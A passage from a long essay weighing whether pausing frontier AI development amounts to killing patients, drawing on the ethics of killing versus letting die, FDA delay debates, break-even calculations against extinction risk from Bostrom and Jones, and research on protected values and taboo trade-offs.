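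It also matters how close the rescue was. In Hanser's sense, someone prevents a rescue only if it would otherwise have happened. Removing a net from under a falling man meets this condition. A frontier model that nobody has trained is further from saving anyone. Scientists would first have to use it to discover a drug, show that the drug works in people, and find someone to manufacture it. A pause in training might delay all of this, or none of it if existing models are good enough or clinical trials are the slowest step. The accusation is therefore much stronger against an official who withholds a finished, working medical system than against one who pauses the training of larger models.

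Under Persson and Savulescu's test, whether an official kills people or lets them die can depend on the form of the law. Suppose anyone may train a model and an official orders a company to stop. If she had been unconscious, the company would have carried on, so she causes any deaths that result. Now suppose the law requires a licence and she never opens the company's application. If she had been unconscious, the company still wouldn't have had its licence, so she only lets people die. The patients could fairly complain in both cases, and it would be strange to call only the first official a murderer.

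She can't excuse herself by pointing out that another agency would have stopped the AI if she hadn't. Woollard discusses an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if the first hesitates. The first assassin has still killed the victim. Her case is different if another laboratory builds an equally good AI on the same day, because then nobody dies from the delay.

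The heir wanted someone to die, whereas a regulator would normally be delighted if every patient recovered during the pause, and her purpose would still have been served. Many philosophers think this difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the view that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good.

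Even so, meaning no harm isn't always a defence. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They only wanted money, but she says they count as murderers in both law and morality. An official who blocked a working cure to protect a political donor's profits would be like them. An official who is trying to prevent a catastrophe has a much better reason, though she may be wrong about the danger.

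Killing people can be murder even when nobody can name the victims, as when someone poisons a reservoir. But it matters whether the regulator could have foreseen that anyone would die. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost anything we do may eventually cause deaths that we can't predict, for example by changing who meets whom. If we counted all of those deaths as harm we had done, we could hardly justify even ordinary acts. It is more reasonable to ask how an act changes people's risks, given the evidence available at the time. A pause might raise a cancer patient's risk of dying from cancer and lower her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. If the pause lowers her total risk, it is hard to see how it wrongs her, even if she later dies of cancer.

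### The invisible graveyard

The best precedent for Andreessen's accusation comes from economists who think governments approve medicines too slowly. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), Alex Tabarrok explains that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a bad drug, newspapers write about the people who died, but when it fails to approve a good one, "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of Tommy from Saginaw, Michigan, who falls ill from a new drug's side effects. Television reporters film him in hospital and later interview his grieving parents. They can't do the same for a child who would have recovered if a drug had arrived sooner, because nobody knows which child it is. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

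In Astral Codex Ten's *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that if the FDA's faster procedure brought AIDS drugs forward by even a few years, it probably prevented a hundred thousand deaths. Another of his examples, which Econlib discusses, is of infants who had to go without a fish-oil formula that doctors already knew worked. This comes closest to the case of an enemy dragging away the net.

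During the Covid pandemic, the American Academy of Pediatrics urged the FDA to use a smaller trial and move faster. In *The Death Toll of Delay* (2021), Tabarrok says he can't recall another major medical organisation doing this. Some delays seem to add little safety. Marginal Revolution reprints figures from New Zealand's ACT party, which complained that the country's regulator took an average of 630 days to approve a high-risk medicine, even though foreign regulators were doing the same work.

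Delay does less obvious harm through the substitutes people use while regulators deliberate. In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), Tabarrok credits the economist Casey Mulligan with the point that people who can't get a vaccine resort to measures such as closing schools and cancelling medical appointments. Nobody has to prove that these measures are safe or effective. Similarly, a hospital that can't yet use an AI to read scans relies on doctors, who also make mistakes.

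Critics of this argument usually cite thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that turned out to cause severe deformities in babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it in 1960. Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, accepts that she might have saved thousands of American lives, but thinks Congress did great damage when it responded to the scandal by requiring proof that new drugs are effective, in addition to proof that they are safe. Kelsey first held the drug back because she thought the company's evidence of safety was inadequate, before she knew about the deformities. Delay can therefore protect people from a danger that nobody has discovered yet, which is part of what supporters of an AI pause hope for.

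Some experts deny that the FDA does much harm. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School said there was no evidence that it blocks innovation or makes it more costly. *Faster approval times should lead to drug innovation and saved lives* (2015) reproduces Tabarrok's reply that the average new drug costs well over a billion dollars to get approved, and that the required trials account for much of this. That is a good reply about cost, but doctors also need trials to find out whether a drug works, and people can die if they take a useless drug instead of one that works.

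Of 222 drugs that the FDA approved over ten years, it later took only three off the market, though about 30 per cent received new warnings, according to Slate Star Codex. Critics can say that an agency with so few failures must be rejecting good drugs, while defenders can say that its caution is working. We can't tell who is right by looking only at the drugs it approved.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial by luck. They calculated what that chance should be to do patients the least harm overall, given how deadly each disease is. The result was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer, which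 is less deadly. By this measure, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. This supports Tabarrok's complaint about dying patients but contradicts the idea that faster approval always saves lives.

Many economists agree with Tabarrok. *Quotations* lists many who favour looser rules, and its compilers found only three who had written anything on the other side. They admit the list is quite incomplete, and economists content with the FDA have less reason to write about it.

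These critics make a strong case that delay can lead to many deaths, but they explain the delay by the FDA's incentives, which an economist can want to change without thinking that anyone at the agency is a killer. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Alexander says that FDA officials are "doing the best they can" in a job where they must avoid approving bad drugs but nobody blames them for delaying good ones. He finds it hard to blame even the people who gave them that job.

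The case against delay is also easier to make for medicines than for frontier AI. By the time the FDA reviews a drug, its maker has usually tested it on people with a known disease. The main danger is to the patients who take it, and a dying patient can reasonably choose to accept a large risk. If a powerful AI goes badly wrong, it may kill people who never used it or agreed to the risk.

### Deaths from haste

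If causing deaths through delay is murder, causing deaths through haste should be murder too. Suppose a company skips a month of tests and releases a medical AI that prescribes fatal doses to a hundred patients. In Foot's terms, the company has started a fatal sequence, as the hospital would if it made the poisonous gas. Philosophers disagree about whether a regulator who delays a cure has killed anyone, but few would say that this company merely let the patients die. Rachels would consider killing and letting die equally bad. None of these views supports calling delay murder while excusing haste.

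An accelerationist might say that criminals who misused AI would be to blame for most deaths involving it, and that the company would only have made their crimes possible. That may be true in some cases. But a regulator who delays a cure also only makes deaths possible, since the disease kills the patients. If the criminals' part in the deaths excuses the company, the disease's part should help excuse the regulator. The company might also say that it meant well and expected to save more people than it harmed, but a regulator who orders a pause can usually say the same.

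If Andreessen is right that AI can't cause a catastrophe, a pause meant to prevent one is a terrible mistake. But a regulator who has looked carefully at the evidence and disagrees with him is still only mistaken. To call her a murderer, he would have to show that she knew AI couldn't cause a catastrophe, or that she didn't care whether it could.

If people who want a pause accuse AI companies of gambling with other people's lives, they should hold themselves to the same standard. They need to count the patients who die during a pause, rather than treat them as victims of bad luck, and explain why the pause is worth those deaths.

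Andreessen could give up the word "murder" and keep most of his concern about slowing AI. The philosopher Warren Quinn thought that killing is harder to justify than letting someone die, but that the two may be equally bad when neither is justified. He thought blame depends mostly on the person's motive and on how much harm they could expect to cause. By his reasoning, delaying AI can be a very serious wrong, sometimes as bad as killing, if the person responsible should have foreseen that people would die and lacked a good enough reason for the delay.

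People who delay AI should therefore have to explain what danger they are trying to prevent, why a shorter or narrower measure wouldn't work, and what evidence would persuade them to stop. If they have good answers, they haven't murdered anyone, even if patients die during the delay. "Murder" might fit an official who knowingly kept a working cure from dying people to please a donor. An accelerationist who accepts this weaker claim can still oppose a pause, but he has to consider its supporters' reasons and should change his mind if they are good enough.

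## How many lives a delay might cost, and what risk would justify it

Someone who accepts that delaying AI does harm still needs to know how much. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so even a short delay to a technology that prevented many of those deaths could be disastrous. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, and a small chance that all of them die is also disastrous.

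### A break-even rule

Imagine a technology that would prevent a share f of all deaths once people were using it, and a pause that makes it arrive d years later. The delay costs 62 million × f × d lives. If the pause also lowers the chance of everyone dying by r, it saves 8.2 billion × r lives on average. The two numbers are equal when

r = (62 million / 8.2 billion) × f × d ≈ 0.0076 × f × d

The pause saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 × f × d percentage points.

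For example, if the technology would halve the number of deaths worldwide each year and the pause delays it by six months, f and d are both 0.5. About 15.5 million people would die because of the delay, roughly the death toll of the First World War. The pause would break even if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.19 percentage points, or about 1 in 530.

| Delay | Share of deaths the technology would prevent | Lives lost | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
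|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 310,000 | 0.004 points |
| 6 months | 50% | 15.5 million | 0.19 points |
| 1 year | 50% | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| 10 years | 100% | 620 million | 7.6 points |

Whether a pause could cut the risk that much depends on how large the risk is to begin with. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone should support the pause in the example if it would remove a fiftieth of that risk. At 1 per cent, it would have to remove nearly a fifth. At 0.1 per cent, the pause couldn't be worth it even if it made AI perfectly safe. Andreessen thinks the risk is zero, and if he is correct about that, he is right to reject the pause.

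The rule gives a death from delay the same weight as a death in a catastrophe. Someone who thinks preventing a rescue is less bad than killing would accept a pause for a smaller gain in safety. The rule also leaves out disasters that kill some people but not everyone. If the worst AI could do were to kill 82 million people, the pause in the example would have to cut the probability of that by 19 percentage points to be justified.

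We could also count years of life instead of lives. People who die in a given year are older than average, so saving them usually gains fewer years than saving a typical person. If the people AI cures live another 20 years on average, and a typical person has 40 years left, the break-even point halves to 0.38 points times f times d.

### When AI could make people live for centuries

Bostrom, the philosopher whose paper on dangerous technologies had alarmed bayeslord, has made the most detailed case that delay is harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People would then die only at the rate healthy young adults do now, and could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40.

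He first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom therefore compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

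Someone who pauses can still launch later, so the 97 per cent figure isn't an argument against a pause. Longer lives don't make a pause much harder to justify either, because anyone who dies, whether during the delay or in a catastrophe, loses 1,400 years. The break-even point therefore returns to 0.76 points.

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. The best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

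Here p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r is now the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

If p is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. At 50 per cent the wait is more than nine years, and at 5 per cent there is no wait. The longest waits come when research is fairly slow, because very fast research needs little time and waiting achieves nothing if research makes no progress.

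These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom models a life expectancy of 40 years as a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. With 8.2 billion people, that means 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. Real death rates are low for most people alive now and rise as they age. The best length for a pause depends on how many people are dying around the time of the pause, so the constant rate overstates the loss of life from a short pause.

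With the actual death rate of 0.76 per cent, the wait in the first example rises from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, but the correct wait would still be much longer than eight months. Bostrom's model therefore supports haste less than his tables suggest.

A more elaborate version divides the wait into the time before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a pause between building it and using it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help. He assumes they reduce the risk at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry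 a 20 per cent risk of extinction, the best pause after it is built is about nine months.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An accelerationist would welcome the first half, and in many of Bostrom's scenarios it would be best to reach AGI sooner than expected. But in the second half he recommends holding back a finished system, perhaps the most valuable product ever made, while people die. If any deceleration of AI is a form of murder, this delay would count as murder too.

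He also considers safety tests whose results can change the plan. In one scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let developers launch earlier. In another, it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2. In both cases, people are better off on average with the tests, as long as those in charge act on the results.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A 90-year-old with heart failure has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy teenager has time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since poor and ill people tend to have fewer years left. But if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, people could wait much longer for it.

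### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what people care about apart from their own well-being. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, arguing that old people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake roughly cancel out young people who want speed for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this covers only people alive today, many of whom also care about future generations.

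A critic on the forum LessWrong made a similar point about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. If immortality for the present generation is all that matters and only AI can provide it, the critic wrote, then of course one should gamble almost everything on AI. Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, as he had done with other views in earlier papers.

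That is a fair defence of the exercise, and Bostrom says it doesn't imply any particular policy. But an average doesn't show how the years of life are distributed. In the 97 per cent calculation, a policy that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would score as well as a 97 per cent chance of extinction. Hardly anyone would call that policy acceptable. Bostrom's later models reduce the problem by giving less weight to very long lives, though they still use averages.

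We don't know how much weight most people give to humanity's survival. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants didn't consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Bostrom wrote that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. The critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. All of this could be true if people care about future generations but much less than about their own families.

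Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have risky surgery, but whoever launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Häggström thinks developers should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A dying patient could answer that nobody asked for her consent to a pause either. Her objection supports giving her a vote, but it doesn't justify letting an AI company decide for everybody.

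### Riches and survival

Accelerationists also expect AI to make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, perhaps 10 per cent a year, but brings a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans behave as though a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them.

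If δ is 1 per cent, g / δ is 10, so people should use the AI for a while. How long depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, as economists often assume, they should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being has an upper limit, which is another standard assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If δ is 2 per cent, they should never start, because g / δ is then only 5.

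Jones made up these risks for illustration, so the results don't tell us when to stop. They do suggest that wealth alone is a poor reason to risk everyone's lives. In a second model, he supposes that people face the danger only once, when they adopt AI. The highest risk they should accept is

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

With the same upper limit on well-being, raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year justifies a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction. Even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

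This supports Andreessen's decision to base his accusation on deaths rather than lost income, but not his opposition to every delay. Jones asks whether to adopt a risky AI or do without it, and notes it may be best to wait while research makes it safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his original results, and corrected code shows that pausing is the best choice for some values.

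### Counting future generations

The case for speed seems overwhelming at first if we count people who don't exist yet. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagines a civilisation that settles the Virgo Supercluster, which has about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than 10 trillion human lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

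Yet Bostrom concludes that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety first. Stars and galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a 1 per cent chance of losing that future is as bad as losing 10 million years of it. He therefore estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is far longer than any pause that anyone has proposed.

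He already saw in 2003 that someone concerned only with people alive today would reach a different conclusion, because that person has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people will die of old age before the technology arrives. The 2026 paper carries out this calculation, so it doesn't retract the earlier one.

The argument holds even if people never settle other galaxies. About 130 million babies are born each year. If we count everyone who would be born over the next thousand years at that rate, extinction would end or prevent about 138 billion lives instead of 8.2 billion. The six-month pause in the earlier example would then save as many lives as it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 9,000.

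Jones gets the opposite result in one case. If people hardly discount the future and AI halves the death rate, he finds that they should accept a risk of about 90 per cent, because so many future people would live longer. This is because people in his model must either adopt AI now or lose those longer lives for good. If people could have a safer AI a few years later, future generations would still get nearly all of the benefit and would have a strong reason to prefer the delay.

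This is awkward for accelerationists, who tend to think on a large scale. Andreessen wants 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets. A pause would postpone that future, but extinction would prevent it. The founders of e/acc want intelligence to spread and don't mind whether it is biological, so they might not count it as a loss if AI replaced humanity and spread through space without us. But then they could hardly object to a pause on the grounds that patients would die during it.

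### Delays that achieve nothing

If a delay doesn't make AI safer, nothing makes up for the deaths it causes. Bostrom lists many ways a delay could fail to improve safety. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help. A temporary measure could also become permanent.

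A pause could increase the danger. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, developers may make a sudden leap when it resumes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, separates the risk from further development, which a pause stops, from the risk posed by existing systems, which continues. Another month of waiting is therefore worthwhile only if what the laboratory learns in that time reduces later risk by more than the existing systems add.

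These are good reasons to demand a plan for what researchers will do during a pause, and we can include them in the calculation. Someone who thinks the six-month pause has only a one in four chance of making AI safer should require it to cut the risk by 0.76 points if it works, instead of 0.19. If they think it might also backfire, they should require a larger cut.

### How many deaths faster frontier models would prevent

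The examples so far have mostly assumed that AI would halve the world's deaths, which would save 31 million people a year. That is far more than anyone can attribute to AI now. Many people also die for lack of treatments that already exist, and a more capable model doesn't by itself provide the clinics or the nurses' wages needed to deliver them.

Testing a drug can take years after AI has helped find it. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, and began testing it in people in the early 2020s. The drug was still in trials in late 2026. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would probably not have delayed the drug, because its trials began before OpenAI released GPT-4.

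A pause can still lead to deaths when drug trials are long. If it delays the discovery of a drug by six months and the trials take as long as before, patients also get the drug six months later. Long trials postpone the resulting deaths but may not reduce their number. A pause leads to fewer deaths if medical progress is limited by something other than discovery, such as a shortage of money or patients for trials. It also leads to fewer if existing models can do the same work, or if researchers catch up quickly afterwards.

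Existing models can do some impressive medical work. In a Microsoft study, an AI system diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and it was right much more often than physicians were.

The study didn't measure deaths, and real patients are harder to deal with than simulated ones. Some will have illnesses that nobody can treat even after a correct diagnosis. Still, doctors who used such a system well could probably save many lives. A pause in training larger models wouldn't stop them from using it, because it already exists, but a rule that kept it out of hospitals would. People who want to prevent deaths in the next few years should therefore worry more about slow adoption of good medical AI than about a pause.

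A much more capable model might change this. If AI could do most of the work of a medical laboratory, it might find treatments that no present system could, and a pause would postpone them. But even Bostrom, who hopes for an end to ageing, thinks systems close to AGI are unlikely to bring a large fall in deaths quickly. New treatments have to go through trials and then reach patients around the world.

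A more cautious guess is that a six-month pause would cause a six-month delay in improvements that prevent 1 per cent of deaths. That delay would lead to about 310,000 deaths. To save as many lives on average as it lost, the pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.004 percentage points, or about 1 in 26,000.

### What a sum of lives can't prove

Accelerationists who object to a pause because millions would die must also count the deaths it might prevent. They can accept all of this arithmetic and still oppose every pause proposed so far. They may think that the danger is tiny, that governments would waste the time, or that medical progress is about to become very fast. But these are estimates, and accelerationists should change their minds if the estimates turn out to be wrong.

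He could refuse to add up lives and say that nobody may cause even one death by delaying AI, whatever the benefit. The number of people who die each day would then be irrelevant, since a single death would rule out a pause. He would also have to explain why the rule doesn't apply to AI companies that risk lives by rushing.

A more plausible argument for a firm rule is that people are bad at making these calculations. Officials might exaggerate every danger and turn each short pause into a long one, so a society that never paused might do better than one that judged each case separately. People often adopt strict rules for reasons like this, as when a recovering alcoholic refuses even one drink. But the case for such a rule still depends on its results, so if a danger were large enough and a pause clearly reduced it, the same concern for results would justify breaking the rule.

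## What experiments show about values people say they will not trade

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied people who say that no benefit could justify some act, such as felling an ancient forest or giving up holy land. They have tested how these people react to different offers and how often their refusals have exceptions. The researchers recruited students, internet users, settlers and refugees. They did not set out to study supporters of e/acc, so applying the results to accelerationists requires some inference.

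### Rules about acts

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that people who refuse a trade are following a rule about what they may do, not thinking only about the results. They predicted that such people would think destroying a small forest is about as bad as destroying a large one, and would refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if refusing saved no trees. These people would also see the rule as a moral obligation, get angry at the thought of a trade, and persuade themselves that no trade is necessary. In five studies, these attitudes went together with refusing to trade. The pattern held even when the experimenters couldn't tell which value an answer was about, so people weren't just trying to look principled.

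Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration" will lead to deaths sounds like a rule of this kind. But he justifies it by the number of deaths, and a ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than a week's delay. Someone who follows a rule against slowing AI should condemn both delays about equally, but someone counting deaths should object much less to the shorter one.

It is harder to tell whether an accelerationist is denying that a trade is necessary. He may have concluded from the evidence that AI can't cause a catastrophe, or he may believe it because he would otherwise face a horrible choice. Supporters of a pause who insist that no patient would suffer from it may be avoiding the same choice.

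### A child's life against a million dollars

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) distinguish taboo trade-offs, which set something sacred against an ordinary good such as money, from tragic trade-offs, which set one sacred thing against another.

Researchers asked 228 people to judge Robert, a fictional hospital director. Some read that he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a dying five-year-old, or use the money for equipment and doctors' salaries. Others read that he had one liver and had to choose between two dying boys. The story also said what Robert chose, and whether he chose quickly or after long thought. They combined the answers into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

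| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Keeps the money instead of saving Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saves one boy instead of the other | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look worse when the choice involved money, even if he saved Johnny in the end, but better when he had to choose between two boys. People who had read the version about money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the story made these readers feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values, though it may just have reminded them that hospitals need organs.

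A pause that might cause some deaths and prevent others is a tragic trade-off, so the murder claim, though it sounds fiercer, may leave more room for bargaining than the belief that progress is sacred. Someone who cares above all about patients' lives should respect an official who agonises over whether to order a pause, while someone who holds acceleration sacred would resent her for even considering it.

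This only works if the accelerationist believes the danger is real. Andreessen doesn't, so he thinks a pause would sacrifice patients' lives only for officials' power and big companies' profits. To him that is a taboo trade-off, and changing the length of the pause would not make it acceptable. People who want to bargain with him would first have to persuade him that AI could kill people on a large scale.

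Even when there are lives on both sides, people don't always weigh them equally. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 63 people about choices such as whether to start a vaccination programme that would save 1,000 children from an epidemic but kill 100. Across eight choices, some of them about forests or endangered species, people were willing on average to cause only about half as much harm as they prevented. Those with more protected values tended to accept even less. Someone who saw a pause as killing and applied the same ratio would still accept the six-month pause in the earlier example, but only if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.38 percentage points instead of 0.19.

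The people in these experiments who most resemble accelerationists are probably 12 libertarian students. In the early 1990s, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of campus political groups, including a Rand-Hayek Study Group, about buying and selling votes, body parts, the right to adopt orphans and the like. Liberals, conservatives and Marxists were outraged, but the libertarians hardly minded and thought auctioning adoption rights was a good idea. They directed most of their anger at "moral busy bodies", people who keep inventing injuries to third parties to justify new regulations.

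Andreessen, another admirer of Hayek, says much the same about people who warn of AI catastrophe. If other accelerationists resemble these students, an offer of money is unlikely to insult them, but the suggestion that their work endangers strangers may well anger them. Twelve students from thirty years ago are very weak evidence, though, and some followers of e/acc, such as Garry Tan, aren't libertarians.

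### Offers that make people angrier

The choices about Robert were imaginary, and the people judging him had nothing to lose. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, put more realistic choices to 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises, and some said that their people should never make such a compromise, however great the benefit. Among the settlers, 46 per cent said this about giving up land. Among the students, 54 per cent said it about Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to Israel, and about four in five refugees said it about the right of return.

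The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a peace deal. In one set of deals for settlers, the basic version had Israel withdraw from 99 per cent of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state there. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians also gave up their claim to a right of return. This last concession was purely symbolic because the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel.

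The extra benefits made people who merely disliked the compromise less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect. They made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. But a symbolic concession by the other side calmed the absolutists. Among the students, for example, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. It didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were probably responding to the gesture itself.

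Scott Atran, one of the researchers, later also worked with Iranians, Indonesians, Indians and Afghans. In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), he reports that material offers also backfired over values with no religious origin, including Iran's right to nuclear capability. A technology can therefore become sacred, and AI may already be sacred to some accelerationists.

Such people might take offence if a government offered them tax breaks or cheap electricity in return for a pause. They might respond better if campaigners for a pause conceded something that mattered to the campaigners themselves. For instance, someone who dislikes the idea of superintelligence could publicly accept that people have a right to build it once it is safe. This would not shorten the pause, but it would acknowledge what accelerationists value.

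An offer of safety might not help. One deal also offered settlers a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism. This made the absolutists angrier too, although it would presumably save Jewish lives. They apparently saw it as a bribe to give up something sacred. Someone who holds acceleration sacred might react the same way to a promise that a pause would make them safer. A choice with lives on both sides is a tragic trade-off only for people whose sacred value is life.

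These experiments measured anger and support for violence, and the deals were hypothetical. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent review that draws on later behavioural and brain studies, still warns that material incentives could backfire with the most committed fighters, but it acknowledges that people may also do a good deal of calculating.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* gives more reason for hope. It tested 256 possible deals on representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. That recognition is close to a concession that Ginges and colleagues had treated as taboo for Palestinians. Both results can be true, because a population can prefer a deal on the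 whole while a large minority finds it unforgivable. Even if some accelerationists would never accept a pause, the movement as a whole might, depending on how many absolutists it contains and how much influence they have.

### Absolutes with exceptions

Baron and Leshner tested how firm absolute refusals are by reading 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57 per cent of cases, the students said that no benefit could ever make the act acceptable. When the interviewer asked them to imagine such a benefit, they could do so for about half of these acts, but they changed their answers only about a tenth of the time. Admitting that an exception is possible therefore doesn't always weaken a refusal.

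Small probabilities had a clearer effect. In another experiment, 49 people played a US official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might, for instance, halve child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries, but it might also kill one in every million people who ate it, or drive species to extinction. Some people said they would approve the wheat only if it did no harm, or would never approve it. Yet these people approved it 43 per cent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 7.5 per cent of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten.

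Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits the people who approved the wheat, but in most cases people who had said they would accept no harm still refused, even when the odds of harm were one in ten million.

According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people often go along with a taboo trade-off if someone presents it as routine or tragic. For example, a hospital that refuses to pay for one child's transplant seems less callous if the money will save other children. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* describes research in which 90 per cent of people opposed markets in organs and adoption rights. Opposition fell to 60 per cent after the researchers asked for people's reasons and changed the proposals to address them, so many people had been objecting to particular consequences.

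Describing a choice differently may not change the minds of the people who care most about it. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin gave people choices about the environment and described the outcomes either positively or negatively. The wording strongly affected people with few protected values but had no effect on people with strong ones. The protected values in this study were also more often duties to act than bans on acting, the reverse of what Baron and others had found. Andreessen similarly views developing AI as a moral obligation. Someone who feels such a duty breaks it by waiting, so calling a pause "pacing" or "a safety review" probably won't make it more acceptable to them.

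### When an opinion becomes a moral conviction

People can hold the same opinion for different reasons. Luttrell and Togans (2021) give the example of two people who dislike eating meat, one because he thinks producing it is immoral and the other because he doesn't like the taste. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure the difference by asking people how closely their position is connected to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. In 2005 they found that people with strong moral convictions kept a greater distance from those who disagreed, and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling the dispute.

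Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, reports three studies of moral conviction about political issues. People who saw an issue in moral terms, whether economic or not, were more likely to oppose compromises, punish politicians who made them, and give up material gains. Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard* adds that the best predictors of refusing to compromise were how extreme someone's position was and whether they considered the issue a matter of right and wrong. Later work by Clifford and by Delton and colleagues also linked moral conviction to refusing compromise.

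A correlation alone doesn't show that moral conviction makes people refuse to trade, because they might refuse for some other reason and then explain it in moral terms. *The roots of intolerance and opposition to compromise* argues that absolutism is partly a psychological disposition, so someone who won't bargain about AI might also refuse to bargain about unrelated issues, such as zoning laws.

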